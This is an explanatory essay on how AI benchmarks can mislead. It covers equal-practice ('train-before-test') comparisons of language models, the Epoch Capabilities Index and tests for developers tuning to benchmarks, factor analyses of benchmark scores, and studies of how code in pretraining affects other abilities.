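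They propose keeping the questions private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure, how it is scored and the evidence that the scores are meaningful. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, already works this way. Its owner keeps the questions in current use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

This is the best available arrangement, though it mainly protects against memorised answers. A developer that knows a private test consists of software repairs can still train on software repairs. Truong and colleagues describe a partial remedy from economics, in which the tester doesn't reveal in advance how much each part of the test will count. A developer that wants to be sure of doing well then has to spread its effort over all the parts.

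Testers can also publish the questions once these are no longer useful for testing. Outsiders can then look for bad questions and recheck the old scores, although this comes too late for anyone who has already chosen a model. Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95% on it. They also kept back a few extra problems in case developers had recorded the rest during testing.

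## Giving every model the same practice before comparing

Two models can differ on a benchmark just because one of them was trained on its type of task. New questions of the same type won't reveal this, and neither will a search for leaked questions if the training data contains none. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* matched pretraining text to benchmarks, and even the top-ranked pages had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest question, where 1 would be a perfect match.

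The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They cite the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Afterwards, the organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

### Fifty-six models before and after practice

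Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models (models that have only been pretrained) with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They used GSM8K and MMLU, which is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

They first split the models by date, with the line at November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to describe choices that amount to practice. Qwen's developers put question-and-answer material into pretraining, for example, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how it affected benchmark scores. Moving the line by two months either way didn't change the findings.

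Newer models also tend to have had more computing power, so the researchers needed to separate that from the effect of date. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. The researchers estimated it as six times the number of weights times the number of words and word fragments in the training text.
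- c is the point of emergence, the value of log C below which models only guess.
- α is the slope, or how fast accuracy rises with log C above that point.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options.

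The researchers found that θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Suppose, using made-up figures, that MMLU scores start to rise at 10²² operations and then gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. With 10²³ operations, the equation predicts 25 + 20 = 45% for an older model and 52.3% for a newer one. The older model would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match the newer one.

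The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same material. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was about half a point in size on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer model's 7.3-point lead in the example would almost disappear. The older models improved much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

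Many newer models still had an advantage after the practice, because they had more training compute and models with more compute scored higher. The practice removed only the extra lead that compute couldn't explain. Llama 3 8B also roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had similar training compute but almost nine times as many weights. The smaller model is therefore far cheaper to run, and customers get that benefit whatever caused the scores.

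### Was it really practice?

Heavy fine-tuning might also produce this result by wiping out real differences between models along with differences in practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tried to create the newer models' lead artificially, by giving some practice to a copy of each sufficiently large older model. The practised copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further practice for both groups reduced those leads to 0.6 points.

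They also converted two other tests to the MMLU format, in which the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. These were HellaSwag, which covers common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Testers normally score both by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The table shows the gap, in points, between newer and older models with equal compute.

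| Test | Likeliest continuation | Picking a letter | Picking a letter, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Every column uses the same questions, so if newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had some advantage in the first column too. They seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more.

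The case is weaker for GSM8K. Picking a letter has little use outside exams, but a model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may have learned some mathematics. The experiment shows that practice can account for the newer models' 19-point lead, but that lead may still be useful to someone who wants a model to do school mathematics.

Practice also didn't close every gap. The longer 2024 version of the paper covers five harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead vanished on two of them, GPQA and a reasoning test called MuSR. On a third, it fell by 40% and was no longer significant. It fell by only 33% on the hardest MATH questions and 19% on MMLU Pro. The researchers suspect their practice material was a poor match, since MMLU Pro has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead after practice shrank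 from 2.4 points to 1.6. That supports their explanation, but most of the gap remained, and the newer models may simply have been better at hard questions.

Equal practice also changed the rankings. The average model moved 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places.

### Sudden rises after equal practice

Before the extra practice, small models scored no better than chance on MMLU, and scores began to rise only at about 10²² operations. By Wei's definition this is an emergent ability, because nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the measurement on the older models at several stages of practice.

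| Practice examples | Compute at which MMLU scores leave chance | Variation in scores explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The starting point, the compute a model needs to score above chance, fell to less than a twentieth of its original value. A model trained with 5.6 × 10²¹ operations is below the starting point before practice, so the equation predicts 25% accuracy, the same as guessing. After practice on 64,000 examples, the model's compute is ten times the new starting point. If accuracy rises by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute (again an invented slope), the equation now predicts 40%.

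The last column shows how well a straight line against log C fits the scores. After practice, you could have predicted the large models' scores quite well from the small models' results. Scores still start rising only past a certain point, but that point comes much earlier.

The practice questions came from other tests, so they probably taught the small models few of the facts that MMLU asks about. More likely, the models already had some of this knowledge but couldn't express it by picking a letter. The smallest ones tend to choose option A whatever the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked facts through one model's training and found that the model could typically complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 steps, but needed 99,000 to pick the same fact from a list of options.

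### Sudden rises that come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in 2023 that many sudden rises come instead from the way researchers score answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their argument, a strict measure such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Suppose a model has to give the five-digit answer to an addition problem and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per digit the score is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. The score for whole answers starts near zero and then climbs steeply, even though accuracy per digit rises steadily. Partial credit for each correct digit would remove the apparent jump.

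On this account the researcher should change the scoring, while Hardt's group would change the training. If strict scoring caused the jump on MMLU, the jump should disappear under the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on how close the model's probabilities for the options are to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise with the Brier score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did too, and found that accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve at about the same point in training.

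The metric argument is convincing for long answers that must be exactly right, but it doesn't explain MMLU, where practice is the better explanation. Neither explanation covers every case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks where jumps remain after a change of metric, including French-to-English translation. It also objects to Schaeffer's test for a jump, under which scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would not count as a jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be real. That paper reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures.

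A sudden rise in a score is therefore poor evidence that a new model has a new ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the rise persists with a different metric and a different prompt. It would also be sensible to check whether it persists when every model has had the same practice.

### Do 24 benchmarks agree on the best model?

Benchmarks often disagree about which model is better, even when they are supposed to measure the same skill. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether unequal practice is the reason. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion weights, some base models and some already tuned to follow instructions, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 specialists, and ranked the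 models before and after this training.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before practice and 88% after, so practice removed half of the disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

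After practice, agreement between model rankings on the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Rankings on language-understanding tests then agreed with those on mathematics tests (0.72) almost as well as with each other (0.75). If each model had its own lasting strengths, rankings on such different subjects should have continued to differ more.

After practice, a single number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before. This suggests that much of what looks like a special strength in ordinary testing is a difference in preparation, and that models differ mainly in one common ability. That ability rises with pretraining compute.

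Fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it, so the researchers tested the models before any practice. They measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, such as Wikipedia articles, which none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice for base models (average τ of 0.78), but less well for models already tuned to follow instructions (0.51). The base-model result is good evidence that practice reveals an ability the models already had.

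The common ability may look more dominant in this study than it would among leading models. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and almost any fair test would rank the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice or similar, and none tested coding. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks where fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. So the study doesn't show whether a model that leads in software repair would also lead in writing after equal practice.

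### When equal practice is the wrong comparison

Giving a model extra practice requires access to its weights or a company that lets customers fine-tune it. Many commercial developers don't make this easy, and outsiders can't apply the method to those models at all. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt blame the developers, but that doesn't help a buyer who has to choose now.

The method is also expensive. Fine-tuning the 56 models in the first study took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, or about $30,000 at $3 an hour, and each of today's largest models would cost far more. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is cheaper but does not replace fine-tuning. The first study's standard tests already included five examples, and the newer models still led by 7 and 19 points.

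Many recent benchmarks come without training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate training set. The model trains on one example, then practises by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's remaining questions. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together. The method still needs access to the model's training, however, and a benchmark is no longer unseen once a model has practised on it.

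Comparing models after equal practice, even if done perfectly, would be the wrong test for some users. Suppose Model A scores 70% on a company's task as sold and 72% after practice, while Model B scores 60% and then 78%. B is the better choice for a company that plans to fine-tune its model, but A is better for one that wants to start using a model tomorrow, even though A's lead came from earlier practice. Zhang and his co-authors accept this and recommend equal practice alongside ordinary testing.

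Equal practice could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 ICML paper, treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that with current benchmarks the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing strategy alone, so some developer always has a reason to tune a bit more. If the tester tunes every model first, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof depends on conditions the paper calls mild. In practice, the tester's training would have to be thorough enough that a developer's head start no longer helped.

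### Hardt on what benchmarks can still do

In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarized Hardt's view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test questions away, and the field advanced anyway.

His explanation, in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that benchmarks are good for ranking models but not for measuring them. A model's accuracy on one set of pictures doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another, but the models' ranking mostly stays the same, as it did when researchers remade ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era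 designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

That experiment trained every design on the same data, whereas language models are trained on different data. Hardt thinks fine-tuning can make up for this difference. He compares the problem to choosing between a worse student who prepared more for an exam and a better one who prepared less. Anyone who wants the better student, he says, has to adjust for preparation.

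He is less hopeful about combining many tests into one ranking. The more varied the tests are, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant details, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. He also sees no easy way to grade models better than their graders. When a new model is at least as good as the AI judging it, the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

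Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes a similar distinction between a benchmark that shows which direction is better and one that certifies a level of ability. It also warns that a benchmark that gets the direction wrong can mislead a whole field, so there must be good reason to trust its ordering too. The same warning applies to Hardt's rankings. A buyer needs more than a correct ranking, because the best model on the list may still not be good enough for the job.

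## Comparing scores across many benchmarks at once

Giving every model equal practice requires access to the models' training, but an easier check needs only published results. A tester estimates a model's ability from its scores on many benchmarks, uses that estimate to predict its score on one more, and compares the prediction with the score the developer reported.

### Predicting one score from the others

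Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability, one number that applies to every benchmark.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how fast scores rise with capability around that point.

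The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a benchmark has a slope α of 2 and a difficulty D of 1.5, and a model has a capability C of 2.0. Then α(C − D) is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the predicted score is σ(1), or about 73%. A model with 0.12 more capability should score about 78%. For a model at 3.0, the same improvement adds only about 1 point, from 95% to 96%, because the benchmark is so easy for strong models that it barely separates them.

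A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models scored on both. Only differences on the scale are meaningful, so Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. GPT-4 then came out at 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

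Epoch AI, where most of the paper's authors work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index also shows why a gain of 10 points on one benchmark can't be compared directly with a gain of 10 on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The two are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so a model that rises from 145 to 150 on the index should gain about 10 points on WeirdML and about 24 on ARC-AGI. A company that advertised only its ARC-AGI gain would seem to have made more than twice as much progress as if it had advertised only its WeirdML gain.

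### When a score is higher than predicted

Suppose a model's results on other benchmarks put its capability at 2.0. The formula predicts a score of 73% on the coding benchmark in the example above, but the developer reports 88%, which the formula would predict for a model with a capability of 2.5. That half-unit difference equals about 11 months of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, so it deserves an explanation.

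A higher coding score than predicted could come from targeted tuning, but the model may also be unusually good at coding in general, or the developer may have used a better harness than other testers did. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used came from outside sources with differing set-ups. The estimate of the benchmark's difficulty could also be wrong. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. The predictions would then be too low, and a strong new model's score would look suspicious even without targeted tuning.

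A tester should leave the suspicious score out when estimating the model's capability. Including it raises the estimate and hides part of the gap between the actual and predicted scores, especially if the model has few other scores. It also helps to check whether the developer's previous model beat its predicted coding score by the same margin. If it did, the gap is not new to this release.

This check can't detect tuning that every developer does to the same extent. Suppose tuning gives all models an extra 0.3 units of capability on a coding benchmark whose real difficulty is 1.5. Their scores are then the same as untuned models would get on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.2, so the estimated difficulty is 1.2 and no model's score looks inflated.

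### A test for benchmark gaming

Ho and colleagues also used their method to look for gaming across the industry. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight AI labs had publicly reported its own model's score on it. If labs tune their models to these benchmarks, or publish only flattering results, models should look more capable on them than on other benchmarks.

The researchers compared nine benchmarks that labs had reported with ten that labs had not, using only benchmarks created since 2024 to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To give the two estimates a common reference point, they put one benchmark in both groups, then repeated the calculation with a different shared benchmark each time.

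On average, models came out 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. That is the difference between 73% and 78% in the example above, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The paper gives the gain as a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit the faster pace of 0.69 units a year it measured from April 2024.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-value, roughly the proportion of random divisions with a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the shared benchmark. These values are all above the usual threshold of 0.05, so they found no statistically significant evidence that labs tune to benchmarks or report them selectively.

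This null result is weak because a real effect could easily go undetected with 19 benchmarks. If chance gaps follow a bell curve, the p-values imply that only a gap of roughly 0.2 units or more, equivalent to over four months of progress, would have counted as significant.

The definition of "optimized-for" is also rough. A lab may report a score once without tuning for that benchmark, and, as Lambert's account suggests, it may tune for a benchmark it never reports. Training for one benchmark can also raise scores on a similar one in the other group. The paper lists OSWorld as reported and OSUniverse as unreported, but both test whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. If training for OSWorld raises both scores, the gap between the groups shrinks.

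An average over all models can also hide one lab's inflated scores. If a tenth of the models came from a company that had inflated its reported scores by 0.6 units (more than a year's progress), the average gap would grow by at most about 0.06. The researchers had deliberately left out models and agent systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many harnesses built for SWE-bench Verified. This made sense for estimating general capability, but it removed the most obvious cases of tuning before the test.

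The most serious problem is again tuning that all labs share. The method would just treat the reported benchmarks as easier, and the two capability estimates would still agree. Putting one benchmark in both groups doesn't help, because it sets the same reference point for both. So the test can't rule out even a large inflation of scores across the industry. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight labs, funded the paper, and two of the authors work there. The weaknesses are easy to see from the paper's own description, however, and the test was a small part of a study about measuring progress.)

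### Open models do worse on private tests

Comparing groups of developers can reveal differences that an industry-wide average hides. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. It measured the time from when a closed model first reached a certain score, such as 45%, to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

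By 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. You would expect this difference if developers of open models tuned them more heavily to public tests, or filtered test questions out of their training data less carefully.

There are other explanations. The private benchmarks may test skills in which open models are weaker, since all three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category were private. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developer, and a faulty set-up at the host can lower the scores. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, which the analysis counts as private, may have raised the closed models' scores. Comparing public and private tests of the same skill would be much more convincing. Still, the difference of about four months is larger than the gap Ho and colleagues found, and it points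 to a particular group of developers.

Epoch AI says in its answers to common questions about the index that tuning can make the index overestimate some models, and that there is some evidence that open models are tuned more aggressively. It measured an average lag of four months for the best open models between January and May 2026, but warns that the real lag may be longer because of this tuning. A general score built from many benchmarks is harder to inflate than a single result, but a developer that tunes its model to most of the public benchmarks will still raise its score.

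### One main component and "Claudiness"

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model. Epoch AI checked this in 2025 with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model with a high value on this component tends to do well on everything.

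The second component was much weaker, only about as large as random data might produce. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
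| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very advanced mathematics | −0.26 |

A model gets a high value on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The five models with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

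The statistics alone would not justify much confidence in Claudiness. Most models had not taken every test, and Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which could create or exaggerate patterns. The result is still believable because the top five models all came from one company, and the pattern matches that company's known focus on agentic coding.

Later data partly support it. Epoch AI now calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 in general does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but worse on other tests. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general one. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking,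 as it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

An advantage across several coding benchmarks is weaker evidence of gaming than an advantage on one, because leaked answers to a single test can't explain it. But heavy training on coding tasks could explain it just as well as broader coding ability could.

### How closely do benchmarks agree?

Epoch AI has also compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. Rankings therefore agreed almost as well across categories as within them.

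Much of this agreement can come from mixing old and new models. Suppose two benchmarks rank three new models in exactly opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1. Now add three old models that score below the new ones on both benchmarks and rank in the same order on each. The correlation across all six models is +0.77, even though the benchmarks still rank the three models a buyer would consider in opposite orders. Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common.

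Other researchers have tried to count the separate abilities behind the scores, and their answers depend on their data and assumptions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. A factor is an underlying quantity that researchers infer from scores that rise and fall together.

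Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two factors accounted for over 90% of the variation where the data were complete. They then hid some of the known scores and predicted them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. Comparing a model's actual score with its predicted score is another way to flag a suspicious result, but a score 5 points above its prediction is not unusual, since half of the predictions missed by more than 4.6 points. Running the real test is still useful even when the prediction is accurate because, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out, it can show where a model fails or whether it may have seen the questions.

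The number of factors can also depend on the shape of the curve that researchers assume. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In a standard analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Models with more weights tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns argues that this apparent general ability is largely a stand-in for size. When he added size to the analysis and replaced the straight line with an S-shaped curve, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

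The curve seems to have mattered more than size. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors still rose with size. His results are therefore a good reason to distrust any exact percentage for "general ability", but they don't show that general ability is just an effect of size.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The best had one general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Its average error in predicting answers it had not been fitted to was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.23 for a general factor alone. Tuned-in points would appear in a benchmark's own factor, but so would any real skill that only that benchmark measures. The researchers also found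 that as models grew, improvement on one benchmark could accompany worse performance on another. This pattern comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that the first change caused the second.

Even one benchmark can measure more than one ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) divided MMLU's questions into science and technology subjects and all others. Treating these as two abilities predicted models' answers better than treating them as one, but the correlation between the two was 0.965, so a buyer would lose very little by using the combined score.

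### "Deep" and "contingent" general ability

Epoch's 2025 article on Claudiness offers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each. They do so because customers want models that can do many things.

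Benchmark scores look much the same whether models share a general ability or labs have trained each skill separately. Suppose there are ten skills, none of which helps with any other, and a benchmark for each. One lab spends $1 million on training for each skill, a second spends $2 million, and a third spends $4 million. The third lab's model comes first on all ten benchmarks and the first lab's comes last. The benchmarks are perfectly correlated and a single factor describes the results, even though the models have no general ability. The results would be the same if the three labs had raised one shared ability by different amounts.

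AI has produced both narrow and broadly capable systems. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Labs' heavy spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since labs would need them less if every improvement spread by itself. But labs might buy such tasks even if the training did spread well. On the other side, small open models' results agreed more closely across benchmarks after equal practice, which is easier to explain if the benchmarks draw on some common ability.

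General ability is probably part deep and part contingent, and the proportions affect how to read a release announcement. If it is mostly deep, a real improvement in coding should come with better results elsewhere, so a gain on coding tests alone is a reason to suspect tuning. If it is mostly contingent, a gain in coding alone is the normal result of honest work on coding, and a buyer can infer very little from it about the model's writing or legal analysis.

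Epoch suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, and checking whether its results follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them. Tests that the best models fail also get more attention, which makes it hard to assemble a fair sample of unusual benchmarks.

A more direct way to test how training on code affects a model's other abilities is to change only the amount of code in its training and measure those abilities. More scores from finished models won't settle the question, because each lab changes many things at once between releases.

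## Code in pretraining and coding-specialised models

Nearly all large language models train on code, including those not intended mainly for programming. Code made up 4.5% of Llama 2's pretraining data and 17% of Llama 3's, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025). Many developers believe that training on code also teaches models to reason. If they are right, more code should improve a model's results in other subjects too, and a coding gain would be a reasonable sign of a better model overall.

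### Replacing text with code

Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere tested the effect of code in pretraining by training 64 small models, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. They scored the models on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, two of factual knowledge and two of coding.

In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained six models with 470 million weights each, every one on 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The models differed only in how much of the text was replaced with code. The table compares the results with those of the model trained without code.

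| Share of code | Reasoning | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | gain roughly kept | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 3.4% would raise a score of 50% to only 51.7%. A small share of code improved reasoning slightly, but factual knowledge fell as that share rose.

The paper's larger gains depended on the order of training. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of text, with 10% code mixed in, was 8.8% better at reasoning than a model trained only on text. One that started on an equal mix of code and text and then switched to mostly text was 8.2% better on reasoning and about 4% better on facts. A model that kept to the equal mix throughout gained only 3.2% in reasoning. Code seems to have been most useful as preparation for long training on text.

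The paper's figures conflict on whether starting on pure code reduced the model's factual knowledge. One figure puts it 21% behind the model that started on the equal mix, which would place it well below the text-only model. Two others imply a gap of about 4%, which would place it about level with the text-only model.

Code also helped at the end of pretraining, when developers switch to their best data. A final stage with 20% code raised reasoning scores by 3.6% and factual knowledge scores by 10.1%. The same stage without code didn't improve reasoning scores and raised factual knowledge scores by 3.1%.

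The evidence on writing is much weaker. An AI judge compared answers to 200 open-ended requests, and the models trained on code beat the text-only model 6.6 percentage points more often than they lost to it. With so few requests, chance alone would typically move that difference by 6 or 7 points.

### Adding code and keeping the text

When code replaces text, a model can get worse either because it saw less text or because the code itself did harm. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the two. They pretrained models with about 374 million weights in two ways:

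- In the "competitive" setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and code replaced up to 90% of the text.
- In the "additive" setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, and some also saw up to 132 billion tokens of code.

They trained five models for each mixture and fitted a straight line to the scores as the share of code rose. The table uses the slopes of those lines to give the expected change in score, in percentage points, when the share of code goes from zero to 50%.

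| Task | Code replaces text | Code added to text |
|---|---|---|
| Turning sentences with unfamiliar structures into logical formulas | +7 | +8 |
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +6 | +20 |
| General knowledge | −4 | −5 |
| Finding the shared meaning of word parts | −5 | −2 |
| Rewriting active sentences as passive ones | −21 | −13 |

Models gain on tasks that resemble programming, with exact rules and a formal answer, and lose on tasks that test facts and ordinary English. Some of the losses remain in the right-hand column, where no text was missing.

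Models in the additive setting also trained for longer, so Petty and colleagues trained comparison models on the same total amount of data, but with no code. On the passive-sentence task, the fitted lines give a score of 82% for a model trained on twice the usual amount of English and 64% for one whose extra data was code. Oddly, the extra English also lowered the score, from about 91%, so this task may be an unreliable guide. Petty and colleagues list no such comparison for arithmetic, where longer training may account for part of the 20-point gain.

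The general-knowledge and word-part results need more caution because the researchers found them by searching BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, for tasks on which scores fell as the share of code rose. In a collection that large, some tasks will show a downward slope by chance. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the code shares within each task and recalculated the slopes. When code replaced text, the most improved multiple-choice tasks had gained more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The average change was not significant (p = 0.10), and neither was the change among the tasks that did worst (p = 0.74). So there is good evidence that code helped on some tasks, but the evidence that it hurt on others comes mostly from selected examples.

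### How both studies can be right

Both studies found that factual knowledge suffers when code replaces text, though Aryabumi and colleagues emphasise gains and Petty's study emphasises a mixture of gains and losses. Aryabumi and colleagues reported an average over 11 reasoning tests, and an average can rise while scores on grammar or word meanings fall. Their best models were also trained on a large amount of text after the code, whereas Petty's models were trained on both shuffled together.

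The losses when code was added to the text are harder to explain. A small model has limited room to store what it learns, and code may have taken up some of that room. If so, the same code would do less harm to a larger model.

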